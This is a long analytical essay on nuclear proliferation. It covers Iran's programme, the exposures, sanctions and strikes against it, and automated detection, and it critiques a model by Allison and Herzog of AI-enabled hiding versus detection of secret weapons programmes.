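Unlike Libya, Iran had enough engineers to run thousands of centrifuges, and a state that kept them at work for decades. It has enriched uranium to just below weapons grade but has not, as far as outsiders know, built a bomb. Its opponents have exposed its secret plants, cut its oil sales and bombed it in two separate years. Only Iraq has faced as much pressure of this kind, which works by detecting a weapons programme and punishing the state for pursuing it.

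### From exposure to the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak. Iran replied that it had broken no rule at Natanz. Under the original wording of its safeguards arrangements, it did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA had asked its members to accept a stricter version, which requires design information as soon as a government decides to build. Iran did not accept this version until 2003.

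The stricter rule was one of several reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the 1990s inspectors also began to look for what a state had left out of its declarations. They wiped surfaces with cloths and sent the dust to laboratories, which can identify microscopic particles of enriched uranium years after the work that produced them. They bought satellite images and accepted intelligence from member states. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave them information about a country's whole nuclear industry and short-notice access to places where it had declared no nuclear material.

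These methods worked in Iran. Dust samples taken in 2003 contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, and the IAEA traced most of it to second-hand equipment from A. Q. Khan's network. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, and applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had stopped its organised work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003. Exposure may have caused that decision, but so may the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq a few months earlier.

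Iran then resumed enrichment, and in 2006 the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors reported it to the UN Security Council. The council demanded that Iran halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another secret enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow. American and European sanctions on oil and banking followed, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half in 2012.

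Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran also removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and applied the Additional Protocol again. In return, other states lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce the material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

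President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A year later, Iran began breaking the limits one after another. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Two months later it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

### Two wars and a referral

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had never explained uranium traces at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

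Diplomats tried several times to reverse this. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. UN sanctions returned later that month under a clause of the 2015 agreement, and in November Iran cancelled the Cairo arrangement. In February 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Their opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had led the country since 1989, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

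The most intense fighting wound down in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of Grossi's November report. American and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes in mid-November.

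The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The resolution's sponsors complained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board had put off this step for more than a year to give Iran time. A referral in 2006 led to sanctions, but this time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto any action the council proposes. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Inspectors can still establish a violation, but the states that would have to act together no longer agree on a response.

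### Where the uranium is

The last firm figures for Iran's uranium are from the day the bombing began. In June 2026 the IAEA published its estimate of how much uranium Iran held that day as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas.

| Enriched up to | Uranium held on 13 June 2025 (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 |
| 20% | 184.1 |
| 60% | 440.9 |

The last row matters most because uranium at 60 per cent has already undergone nearly all the work of enrichment. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 60 per cent, a plant must remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms, ignoring losses. To reach 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons, it must remove only about four more. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. Iran's 440.9 kilograms contained about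 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is why it was commonly said to have enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further.

Nobody outside Iran can say how much of this survived. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent material remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That would be nearly enough for five weapons by the same measure. The site is a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where a satellite image from 9 June 2025, four days before the first strikes, shows a truck carrying 18 blue containers into the tunnels, as CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026) reports. Grossi said in March that the agency had seen no sign of anyone removing the material, but he called the estimate a best guess and could not confirm that the IAEA's seals were intact.

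Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it on the day the bombing started. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in the same tunnels. Iranian officials have said that the country stopped enriching after the 2025 strikes, but nobody can verify this.

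Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. In the three months to mid-November 2026, they visited only the Bushehr power station, and Grossi could not tell whether Iran had diverted any nuclear material (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). On 29 November, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said that the other sites would stay closed until the IAEA condemned the attacks on them (Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

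Iran is still a member of the NPT, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 1 November that it upheld its commitments. But many Iranian politicians now want to leave. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, quotes a former foreign minister who claimed that all 290 members of parliament would sign a withdrawal bill if the supreme leader agreed. Such bills already exist, and later in November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would pass one quickly once the leadership decided, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Threatening to leave is useful to Iran in negotiations even if it doesn't intend to do so, so the bills are weak evidence that it has decided to build a bomb.

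### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

Iran was under sanctions for most of two decades and still ended up with more enriched uranium than it started with. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that such cases make sanctions look less effective than they are, because sanctions mainly work as a threat. Leaders who expect sanctions, and whose countries depend on American trade and protection, don't start a weapons programme. Those who go ahead have little to lose, so sanctions fail to stop them.

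A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 14 of the 15. The five independent governments start programmes, as does the one remaining dependent government, which thinks it won't get caught. The United States sanctions all six and stops only the dependent one. A count of sanctions episodes would show one success in six, although sanctions and the threat of them restrained 15 of the 20 governments.

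The record would look the same if the 14 had never seriously wanted a bomb, so Nicholas Miller of Brown University looked at when states started programmes and how much they depended on the United States. The American threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that required sanctions. If the threat mattered, programmes should have become rarer after that, especially among states that relied on the United States. Miller tested this prediction on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, and found support for it. According to Miller, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple in the decades after, and the states most dependent on the United States were the most likely to abstain.

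Timing alone would not be convincing evidence, since the main nuclear suppliers also began to coordinate their export controls in the mid-1970s, when the NPT was gaining members. The link with dependence is better evidence, but the states that traded most with the United States were often the ones it defended, so protection could also explain their restraint. South Korea helps to separate the two explanations because it had US protection throughout and still tried to acquire nuclear weapons, then stopped when Washington threatened its loans and reactors. The cases of Pakistan and Taiwan in Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* suggest that a threat can stop a programme already under way only if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

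Iran met neither condition. It had broken with the United States after the 1979 revolution, so it had no American protection to lose and had already lost much of the trade. On this theory, sanctions should not have deterred Iran, and they didn't. But they helped bring about the 2015 agreement, which held Iran's stockpile down for about three years. If the aim was to keep Iran further from a bomb, that was a fair success, though it did not end enrichment. The American withdrawal in 2018 then weakened sanctions as a method, because a threat of sanctions, like an ally's threat to leave, gives a government a reason to comply only if compliance brings relief.

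### Whether attacks delay a programme or harden it

States began attacking nuclear facilities before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a country without nuclear weapons. The first, a British commando raid on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, failed. An air raid the following year delayed production by a few months.

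Attacks have worked best when a nuclear programme depended on a single site. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and neither country rebuilt. In 1991, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities but missed others, partly because the United States did not know they existed. Inspectors found and dismantled much of what was left after the war. More than a decade before the strikes on Iran, Fuhrmann judged that such strikes would be much less likely to succeed than a raid on one reactor, because Iran had spread its work over at least half a dozen sites.

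The argument that attacks harden a government's resolve relies heavily on Osiraq, because Saddam Hussein started a dedicated weapons programme only after the Israeli raid. He might have started one anyway, and the programme never produced weapons-grade uranium. The attack therefore seems to have made Iraq want a bomb more while removing its most developed route to one. Syria made no known second attempt after Israel bombed its reactor, but it had a civil war from 2011, so its restraint is weak evidence of the bombing's effect.

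The June 2025 strikes damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but how long they delayed its programme is uncertain. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and a week later the Pentagon said up to two years. Both estimates concerned how soon Iran could restore what it had lost, which matters less if it can still access 200 kilograms of 60 per cent enriched uranium and has a small, undiscovered enrichment plant. Perry World House judged in November 2026 that the American and Israeli effort to destroy the facilities and force Iran to negotiate away its programme had not so far succeeded.

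There is also evidence that Iran's position is hardening, but only in what its politicians say. In October 2026 Ahmad Naderi, a member of the parliamentary leadership, suggested that Mojtaba Khamenei might revise his father's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The hardline Paydari Front argued that the recent wars proved Iran's need for a deterrent. But Mohsen Rezaei, who runs the Supreme National Security Council, said at the end of that month that the nuclear doctrine had not changed. Outsiders had always disagreed about how much the ruling constrained Iran. If it did, the strike that killed the elder Khamenei also removed that restraint.

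The clearest effect of the attacks was on detection, because the bombing drove out inspectors who were already working in Iran. In Iraq, inspectors had arrived after the bombing, with wide powers. Iran now argues that inspections help its enemies choose targets, and points out that attacks twice followed IAEA findings. They did, but attacks take months to prepare, so the sequence does not show that the findings caused them. Other governments may still notice that the sites Israel and the United States hit hardest were ones Iran had opened to inspectors.

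### What automation adds to the search

People made most of the important discoveries about Iran's nuclear program. Exiles made Natanz public, intelligence agencies found Fordow, and inspectors used cotton cloths to collect the uranium traces behind the 2025 finding. Software can now do part of this work, mainly by processing far more data than analysts have time to read.

Satellite images are the clearest example. A program lines up a new picture of a site with older ones and marks what has changed, such as fresh digging, a new fence or more traffic. It ranks the changes, and an analyst looks at those near the top, compares them with other information and may order a sharper image. The last step is to ask the government for an explanation or send inspectors. The program has to learn from examples, and there are very few known secret enrichment plants. The images also don't show what is underground.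 In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The images did not show what the vehicles carried, and Iran refused the agency's request to go in.

Trade data can point to a site that nobody has thought to photograph. Software can combine customs declarations, company registers and shipping records to find small buyers that share an address or a director. It can then search their purchases for combinations that make little sense for the stated business but would suit an enrichment plant. Each item usually has ordinary industrial uses, so an analyst has to contact the seller or check whether the factory exists. This method would have been well suited to detecting the Khan network, whose customers bought similar parts. It would find less in a country such as Iran, which makes its own centrifuges.

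Inspection cameras are the easiest case for automation, because what they should show is known in advance. A camera in a storage hall records thousands of pictures in which nothing happens. Software can skip those and flag any container that moves on a day when the operator declared no movement. An inspector then watches that part and compares it with the plant's records. But cameras work only where a government allows them. Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022, and better software could not make up for the missing pictures.

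All three methods produce alarms that people have to check, and most alarms will be false because secret plants are so rare. In a hypothetical example, a program screens 10,000 industrial sites once a year, and two of them hide nuclear work. If it flags 90 per cent of the sites hiding nuclear work and 1 per cent of the others, it would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, fewer than two real ones. Analysts would then check every flagged site against procurement data, using a test that also catches 90 per cent of the sites hiding nuclear work and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

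| Stage | Guilty sites flagged, out of 2 | Innocent sites flagged, out of 9,998 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite screening | 1.8 | about 100 | under 2% |
| After the procurement check | 1.6 | about 5 | about 24% |

The second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. But a large, harmless new factory that looks suspicious from above may also buy unusual equipment, in which case both checks would wrongly flag it. Staffing also limits screening. If each of the first hundred alarms takes an analyst two weeks, they occupy between four and five analysts all year. Screening every month at the same rates would need more than fifty. An agency that bought the software without hiring the analysts would have a long list of alarms and little idea which were real.

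The value of an alarm also depends on what a government can do next. If inspectors have access, a 24 per cent chance of a secret plant is a good reason to visit, and a false alarm wastes a few days. Without inspections, other states must either wait or consider bombing a site that probably has no secret plant. Automated detection is therefore more useful alongside inspections than as a replacement for them, but the attacks on Iran ended inspections at the sites that matter most. No single case can show how fast methods of hiding plants improve relative to methods of finding them.

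### AI in the two campaigns

Public accounts of the use of AI in the attacks come mostly from the forces that used it. In June 2025 Israeli intelligence officers told the Associated Press that AI had helped them search large amounts of data for possible targets. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that American forces were using AI tools to sift information within seconds, and that humans made the final decisions about what to strike. Neither account shows that AI found a nuclear site or guided the strike that killed Khamenei.

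Automated targeting would have had little to find at the main nuclear sites, because Natanz, Fordow and the Isfahan complex had been publicly known for years. Faster targeting probably mattered more against missile launchers and air defences, which move. That could still affect proliferation. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, an attacker that can quickly destroy a state's retaliatory weapons expects less harm from a preventive war, so *P* falls and the state is less likely to finish a bomb.

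In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The offer suggests that the US government still wanted human informants, even after two air campaigns and with some of the best surveillance in the world. Governments also offer such rewards for other reasons, including to sow distrust among an opponent's scientists.

### Two lessons for other governments

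A government without nuclear weapons could conclude from Iran that its opponents will find a secret programme and bomb it, and the history partly supports this. Iran's opponents found Natanz before it had enriched any uranium and Fordow before it was finished, and Israel found Syria's reactor before it had started up. But the first strikes on Fordow came 16 years after it was exposed, and in that time Iran built up the stockpile that its opponents are now looking for.

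The case also makes it less clear what a government should learn about openness. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) calls transparency the surest protection against attack. Kaplow (2015) finds some statistical support for a related claim, that states whose treaty memberships indicate support for non-proliferation are less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. But treaty membership is not the same as openness, and a lower average risk is little comfort to a government whose inspected plants become targets. Fuhrmann finds that two other factors matter a great deal. States attack the programmes of countries they have fought before, and every country attacked before it had the bomb was undemocratic. South Korea or Poland would therefore have much less reason than Saudi Arabia to expect the same treatment as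 Iran.

The other conclusion is that only a finished arsenal protects a government. Its supporters can cite Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi, who had no nuclear weapons and were overthrown and later killed, and now Ali Khamenei. They can also cite North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and has not been invaded. The comparison is suggestive but incomplete. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. Iran fired missiles at Israel in both wars, and India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan in May 2025. But they may prevent attempts to destroy the government. North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul long before it had a warhead, so the bomb may not be the only reason nobody has invaded.

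The two lessons are compatible because one concerns having an arsenal and the other concerns getting one. Suppose a government gains *V* if it completes a bomb and loses *A* if an attack stops it first, and let *q* be its chance of finishing in time. Leaving aside the cost of the programme, trying is worthwhile only if *qV* is greater than (1 − *q*)*A*, so *q* must exceed *A*/(*A* + *V*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the government needs a better than even chance of finishing in time.

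Khamenei's death plausibly made a deterrent look more valuable to rulers who fear the same fate, and made being caught without one look more dangerous. If both quantities rise in the same proportion, the required chance of success does not change. The wars would then make some leaders want a bomb more without making the attempt more sensible, and the decision would depend on *q*, the chance of finishing before anyone strikes. A leader could easily overestimate *q*, as Saddam did.

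After the attack on Iran, hedging may look like the worst option. Iran stayed in the treaty and stopped short of a weapon for more than twenty years, which gave its enemies a reason to attack and no nuclear retaliation to fear. A government could avoid Iran's position by keeping its latency too low to alarm anyone, as most states with nuclear power stations do. Or it could hedge where inspectors cannot look, with small plants and material already dispersed, so that other states would no longer know what to bomb by the time they were sure of the danger.

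## A model of the race between hiding and finding a programme

A government's chance of finishing a bomb before anyone attacks depends partly on how long it can hide the work. Allison and Herzog, who expect AI to stand in for some scarce experts, built a mathematical model of the race between hiding a weapons programme and finding it. Nobody had measured most of the model's numbers, so they chose values that seemed plausible. Their paper won a best-paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis, according to Herzog (2025), in *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*.

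### Two indices and the gap between them

The model gives each side a score for each year *t*. *P*(*t*) is how well a state can hide a programme (a different *P* from the one in Debs and Monteiro's theory), and *D*(*t*) is how well inspectors and other states can find it. The Relative Advantage Index is the gap between them, *P* − *D*, and is positive when hiding is ahead. The scores have no natural unit. Allison and Herzog start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 in 2025, because most experts think detection has the advantage today, so the index starts at −30.

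They expect governments to respond to this balance. While detection leads, a government that wants the option of a bomb is safer hedging within the rules. If hiding pulls ahead, a secret programme looks more attractive. A sudden improvement in detection could make a government that is already hiding a programme give up or "sprint", that is, race openly for a weapon.

*P* follows a logistic curve, which rises fast at first and then levels off:

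*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5 × exp(−*gt*))

Here exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and *g* is the growth rate. In year 0 the formula gives 120 / 6, or 20. The ceiling of 120 stands for limits that AI cannot remove, such as the supply of material.

*D* rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection after a shock, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme. Earlier, Cold War fears led the United States to build the Corona spy satellites. Commercial AI, by contrast, improves continuously. In the ordinary case, *D* rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these steps to the introduction of swipe sampling and of routine high-resolution satellite images.

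### From the gap to a number of programmes

The gap determines the chance that somebody detects a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

The 0.10 is a floor. However well a state hides its work, there is always some chance that it comes to light.

| Gap (*P* − *D*) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| −30 | over 99.99% |
| −5 | 89% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +5 | 21% |
| +20 | 10% |

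Allison and Herzog then assume that governments somewhere in the world start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get *R*, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade. The chance of at least one such attempt is 1 − exp(−*R*).

In the baseline, *g* is 0.23. *P* reaches 55, the level of *D* after its first step, in year 6.3, when exp(−0.23*t*) equals (120/55 − 1) / 5, or about 0.236. The second step raises *D* to 59 in year 7, but by then *P* is at 60. Allison and Herzog get an *R* of 0.17, which means a 16 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt. Recalculating from the printed formulas gives an *R* of 0.16.

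A simple approximation shows where this figure comes from. Detection falls from 89 to 21 per cent as the gap goes from −5 to +5, which takes about a year and a half in the baseline. That is quick enough to treat the change as immediate, with other states catching nearly every programme before *P* overtakes *D* and missing about 90 per cent afterwards. *R* is then roughly 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, for each year left in the decade once *P* is ahead. The baseline has 3.7 such years, and 3.7 × 0.045 is 0.17.

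### Three speeds of AI

Allison and Herzog run the model at three growth rates. In the slow scenario, enabling technologies double every three years, roughly as 3D printing has, and AI models stall at the level of a capable graduate student. In the medium scenario, the doubling time is 25 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. In the fast scenario, it is seven months, and *P* is close to its ceiling within about four years.

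They also try each speed with a large investment in detection, which they call a "moonshot". *D* then rises by 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6, reaching 82. The money might buy AI-assisted monitoring, heat-sensing satellites or new particle sensors. Better ways of combining data from different sensors also raise the 0.4 in the detection formula to 0.6, so each point of advantage has a larger effect.

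The expected numbers in the table are the published ones. The years come from solving the growth formula.

| Scenario | *g* | Year *P* overtakes *D*, ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years | Year *P* overtakes *D*, large investment | Undetected attempts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.23 | 6.3 | 0.17 | 10.3 | 0.003 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 4.4 | 0.26 | 7.2 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.19 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.39 |

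The investment removes nearly all the risk in the slow scenario and half of it in the medium one, but barely reduces it in the fast one. Allison and Herzog conclude that if *g* goes above about 1, governments would gain more from export controls, limits on the spread of model weights (the files that contain a trained AI model) and efforts to reduce demand for nuclear weapons.

So far the rate of attempts has stayed the same. But easier hiding might tempt governments that fear of detection now holds back, so Allison and Herzog also let the rate rise with the gap:

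attempts per year = 0.05 × (1 + 3 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × (gap − 40))))

The rate stays near 0.05 when the gap is far below 40 and approaches 0.20 when it is far above. If two or three more states start secret programmes, the expected number of undetected attempts in the fast scenario rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76 per cent chance of at least one. With the large investment, the expected number is 0.90 and the chance is 59 per cent. In the medium scenario the expected number rises from 0.26 to 0.36, and in the slow scenario it hardly changes.

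The printed formula gives slightly different figures, 1.34 for the fast scenario and 0.42 for the medium one. Changing the 0.1 in the formula to 0.2 gives 1.43 and 0.36, so the published runs may have used 0.2. The difference does not affect the main conclusions.

### Why the investment succeeds or fails

The near-zero risk in the slow scenario depends on ending the calculation at ten years. Allison and Herzog write that with the large investment, the time at which hiding overtakes detection goes to infinity. In their own formula, hiding overtakes detection in year 10.3, because *P* rises towards 120 while *D* stops at 82. Over fifteen years, the expected number of undetected attempts is about 0.21 with the investment and 0.39 without it, so the investment cuts the risk by a little under half, compared with 98 per cent over ten years.

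That calculation pessimistically assumes that nobody improves detection again after year 6. Another ten-point upgrade in year 10 would delay the overtaking until about year 12. But governments would have to keep paying for upgrades, and one round of investment would delay the overtaking by about four years.

The investment fails in the fast scenario because Allison and Herzog set the ceiling on hiding at 120 and gave detection no upgrade that would take it past 82. Hiding was therefore bound to win by a wide margin once AI grew quickly, and the investment delays the point where it overtakes detection by only about four months. No evidence favours a ceiling of 120 over one of 70, and with a ceiling of 70 and everything else unchanged, the same investment would cut the expected number in the fast scenario from about 0.38 to 0.04.

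The fast scenario also speeds up only one side. *P* grows about five times as fast as in the slow scenario, while the upgrades to *D* keep the same size and dates. Allison and Herzog have a reason for this, since inspection agencies are slow to adopt new tools. But AI that advanced this fast would presumably also help analysts with satellite images and trade records, at least in the intelligence agencies of rich states.

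They also conclude that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. This is true in the fast scenario, but moving the first ordinary upgrade from year 3 to year 1 lowers the expected number by less than 0.01. In the medium scenario, doubling that upgrade reduces risk more. It delays the overtaking by six months and lowers the expected number by about 0.02, while moving the upgrade forward achieves almost nothing because *P* is still below 50 in year 3. The case for spending early therefore depends on which scenario a government thinks it is in.

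### Statements that do not match the formulas

The paper gives the detection formula twice, with opposite signs. Equation 2 wrongly makes detection more likely as hiding improves. Equation 5, the version with the floor, has the correct sign. The published results clearly come from Equation 5, because Equation 2 would make the slow scenario the dangerous one, at about 0.32, and the fast scenario the safest, at about 0.05. An appendix repeats the wrong sign, so a reader who copied the formula from there would get the ranking backwards.

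A claim about the floor matters more, because it bears on policy. Allison and Herzog write that raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fast scenarios. When hiding is far ahead, other states miss every programme that the floor does not catch, so in the formula the change lowers the share they miss from 90 to 85 per cent, and the expected number falls only from 0.40 to 0.38. The appendix is much closer to the formula, with risk rising by about a quarter when the floor is lowered from 25 to 5 per cent. Even so, Allison and Herzog rank the floor among the two strongest levers and call the ceiling secondary, though they find that changes to the ceiling can shift risk by about 40 per cent.

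They also report an "elasticity" for each scenario, which should measure how much risk changes when the gap changes slightly. But the listed values are each scenario's percentage difference from the medium one. For example, the fast scenario's 0.40 is 54 per cent higher than the medium scenario's 0.26, and its listed elasticity is 0.54. A government cannot use these values to estimate how much one more point of detection would improve safety.

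### Where the numbers come from

Allison and Herzog set the steepness of the detection formula to match an IAEA standard of about 90 per cent detection. But at the opening gap of −30 the formula gives over 99.99 per cent, and it falls to 90 per cent only when the gap is about −5.

The standard is also a setting for planning inspections at known sites, not a record of how often inspectors find secret plants. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists 90 per cent as the "high" probability of detecting missing material and 20 per cent as the "low" one, and inspectors choose a level in advance when they decide how many items to check. If other states missed one programme in ten even when detection was far ahead, the slow scenario with the large investment would produce at least 0.05 undetected attempts in a decade instead of 0.003.

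The rate of 0.05 attempts a year has two sources. One is a judgement that about ten advanced states could build a bomb and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of secretly starting in a given year. The other is Allison and Herzog's count of secret programmes uncovered since 1991. They find four clear cases, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but leave out Iraq and North Korea because those programmes started earlier. That leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year.

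Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. By the usual statistical standard, they are compatible with anything from less than 0.01 to about 0.2 attempts a year. *R* is proportional to the rate when the rate is constant, so its baseline value could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7. The count also leaves out any programme that nobody has found, which is a limitation because the model is about undetected programmes.

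The growth rates come from measures of general technology. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of task leading models could complete, measured by how long it takes a human expert, doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Since 2024 the doubling time has been about three months, so AI itself has improved faster than in any of the three scenarios. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

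This has little effect on the results. With a doubling time of three months, the expected number in the fast scenario rises only from 0.40 to 0.43. It cannot exceed 0.45 unless attempts become more frequent, because the model has only 0.5 attempts per decade and the floor catches a tenth of them.

It is much less certain that hiding a nuclear programme gets easier at the same speed as AI improves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Allison and Herzog treat everything that makes a bomb easier to build as if it also made the work easier to hide. Sometimes it does, for example if a smaller team needs fewer buildings, but a better warhead design does not help conceal an enrichment plant.

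METR's results also show why nobody can work out the ceiling from present trends. The early part of a logistic curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. The choice of ceiling therefore has the least evidence behind it, although it decides whether investment works in the fast scenario.

### What the model leaves out

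The upgrades to *D* arrive on fixed dates, whatever happens to *P*. That conflicts with Montgomery's view that reactions usually cancel much of a new technology's effect. Export controls, for instance, became stricter after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and again after the exposure of the Khan network. A government hiding a programme can react too, by learning from published satellite images which kinds of building analysts find easily and disguising its own.

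If Montgomery is right, the model overstates how far either side can pull ahead. But states cannot react to a programme they have not detected, and reacting takes time. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the Additional Protocol, whereas in the fast scenario hiding overtakes detection in little more than a year. Montgomery's account fits past technologies well, and it would fit a slow or medium advance in hiding better than a very fast one.

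The model also ends with detection, so it leaves out whether a detected programme is stopped and whether an undetected one produces a bomb. Other states knew about North Korea's programme for more than a decade before its first test but did not prevent the test. Of the ten weapons projects that Hymans counts as starting since 1970, only three succeeded. At that rate, 0.17 undetected attempts in a decade would lead to about 0.05 new nuclear states. AI might raise the success rate, which the model does not include.

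### What it can support

Allison and Herzog acknowledge many of these limits. They call the model a heuristic for organising thinking about the race, and they compare several scenarios because they do not trust any single set of probabilities. They say that the numbers governing how easier hiding tempts more states rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". They also accept that real decisions to build a bomb are not independent, and that the model leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics. *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), an online version that lets users change the settings, describes the model as a conceptual framework and not a forecast.

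The precise figures therefore deserve very little weight, including the 98 per cent reduction in risk from early investment. It is also uninformative that the fast scenario stays the most dangerous when Allison and Herzog change the settings in their robustness checks. A faster-growing *P* overtakes *D* sooner, so more programmes escape under almost any settings.

The model does support a conditional argument about investing in detection. Better detection can make governments safer for good if there is a limit to how well a state can hide a programme and detection can exceed that limit. If hiding can outdo the best detection they could build, the investment can only gain them time. To find out which is true, researchers would have to study physical signs such as heat, construction and purchases, and estimate how much AI could help a state reduce each one.

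The model also shows that the number of undetected programmes depends heavily on how many governments try. With attempts at a constant 0.05 a year, even perfect hiding produces fewer than one undetected programme every twenty years, because of the floor. When attempts become four times as common, the limit rises to 1.8 per decade. An ally's guarantee or a regional agreement that reduced the number of attempts would lower the risk in every scenario, even the one in which detection fails.

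## Pakistan: the burden of controlling an arsenal

A government that builds a bomb then has to control it. Pakistan's army, which guards the country's arsenal, has taken over the government four times since independence in 1947. If the burden of control discourages governments from acquiring nuclear weapons, the effect should be strongest in countries like Pakistan, where leaders have reason to fear the army.

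### Always and never

In the early 1990s the political scientist Peter Feaver described the always/never dilemma. Leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and are never used without one. Arceneaux (2019) explains in *Beyond the Rubicon* that any effort to make an arsenal more reliable weakens its protection against accidents and unauthorised use, while safety measures leave it more exposed to an enemy's first strike.

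A crew can quickly fire a warhead already on its missile, but it could also do so by accident or against orders. Storing the parts separately makes that much harder, but putting them together takes time, and an enemy could strike first. A permissive action link, a lock that needs a code to arm the weapon, has a similar drawback. If the only people who know the code die, the weapon may be useless when needed.

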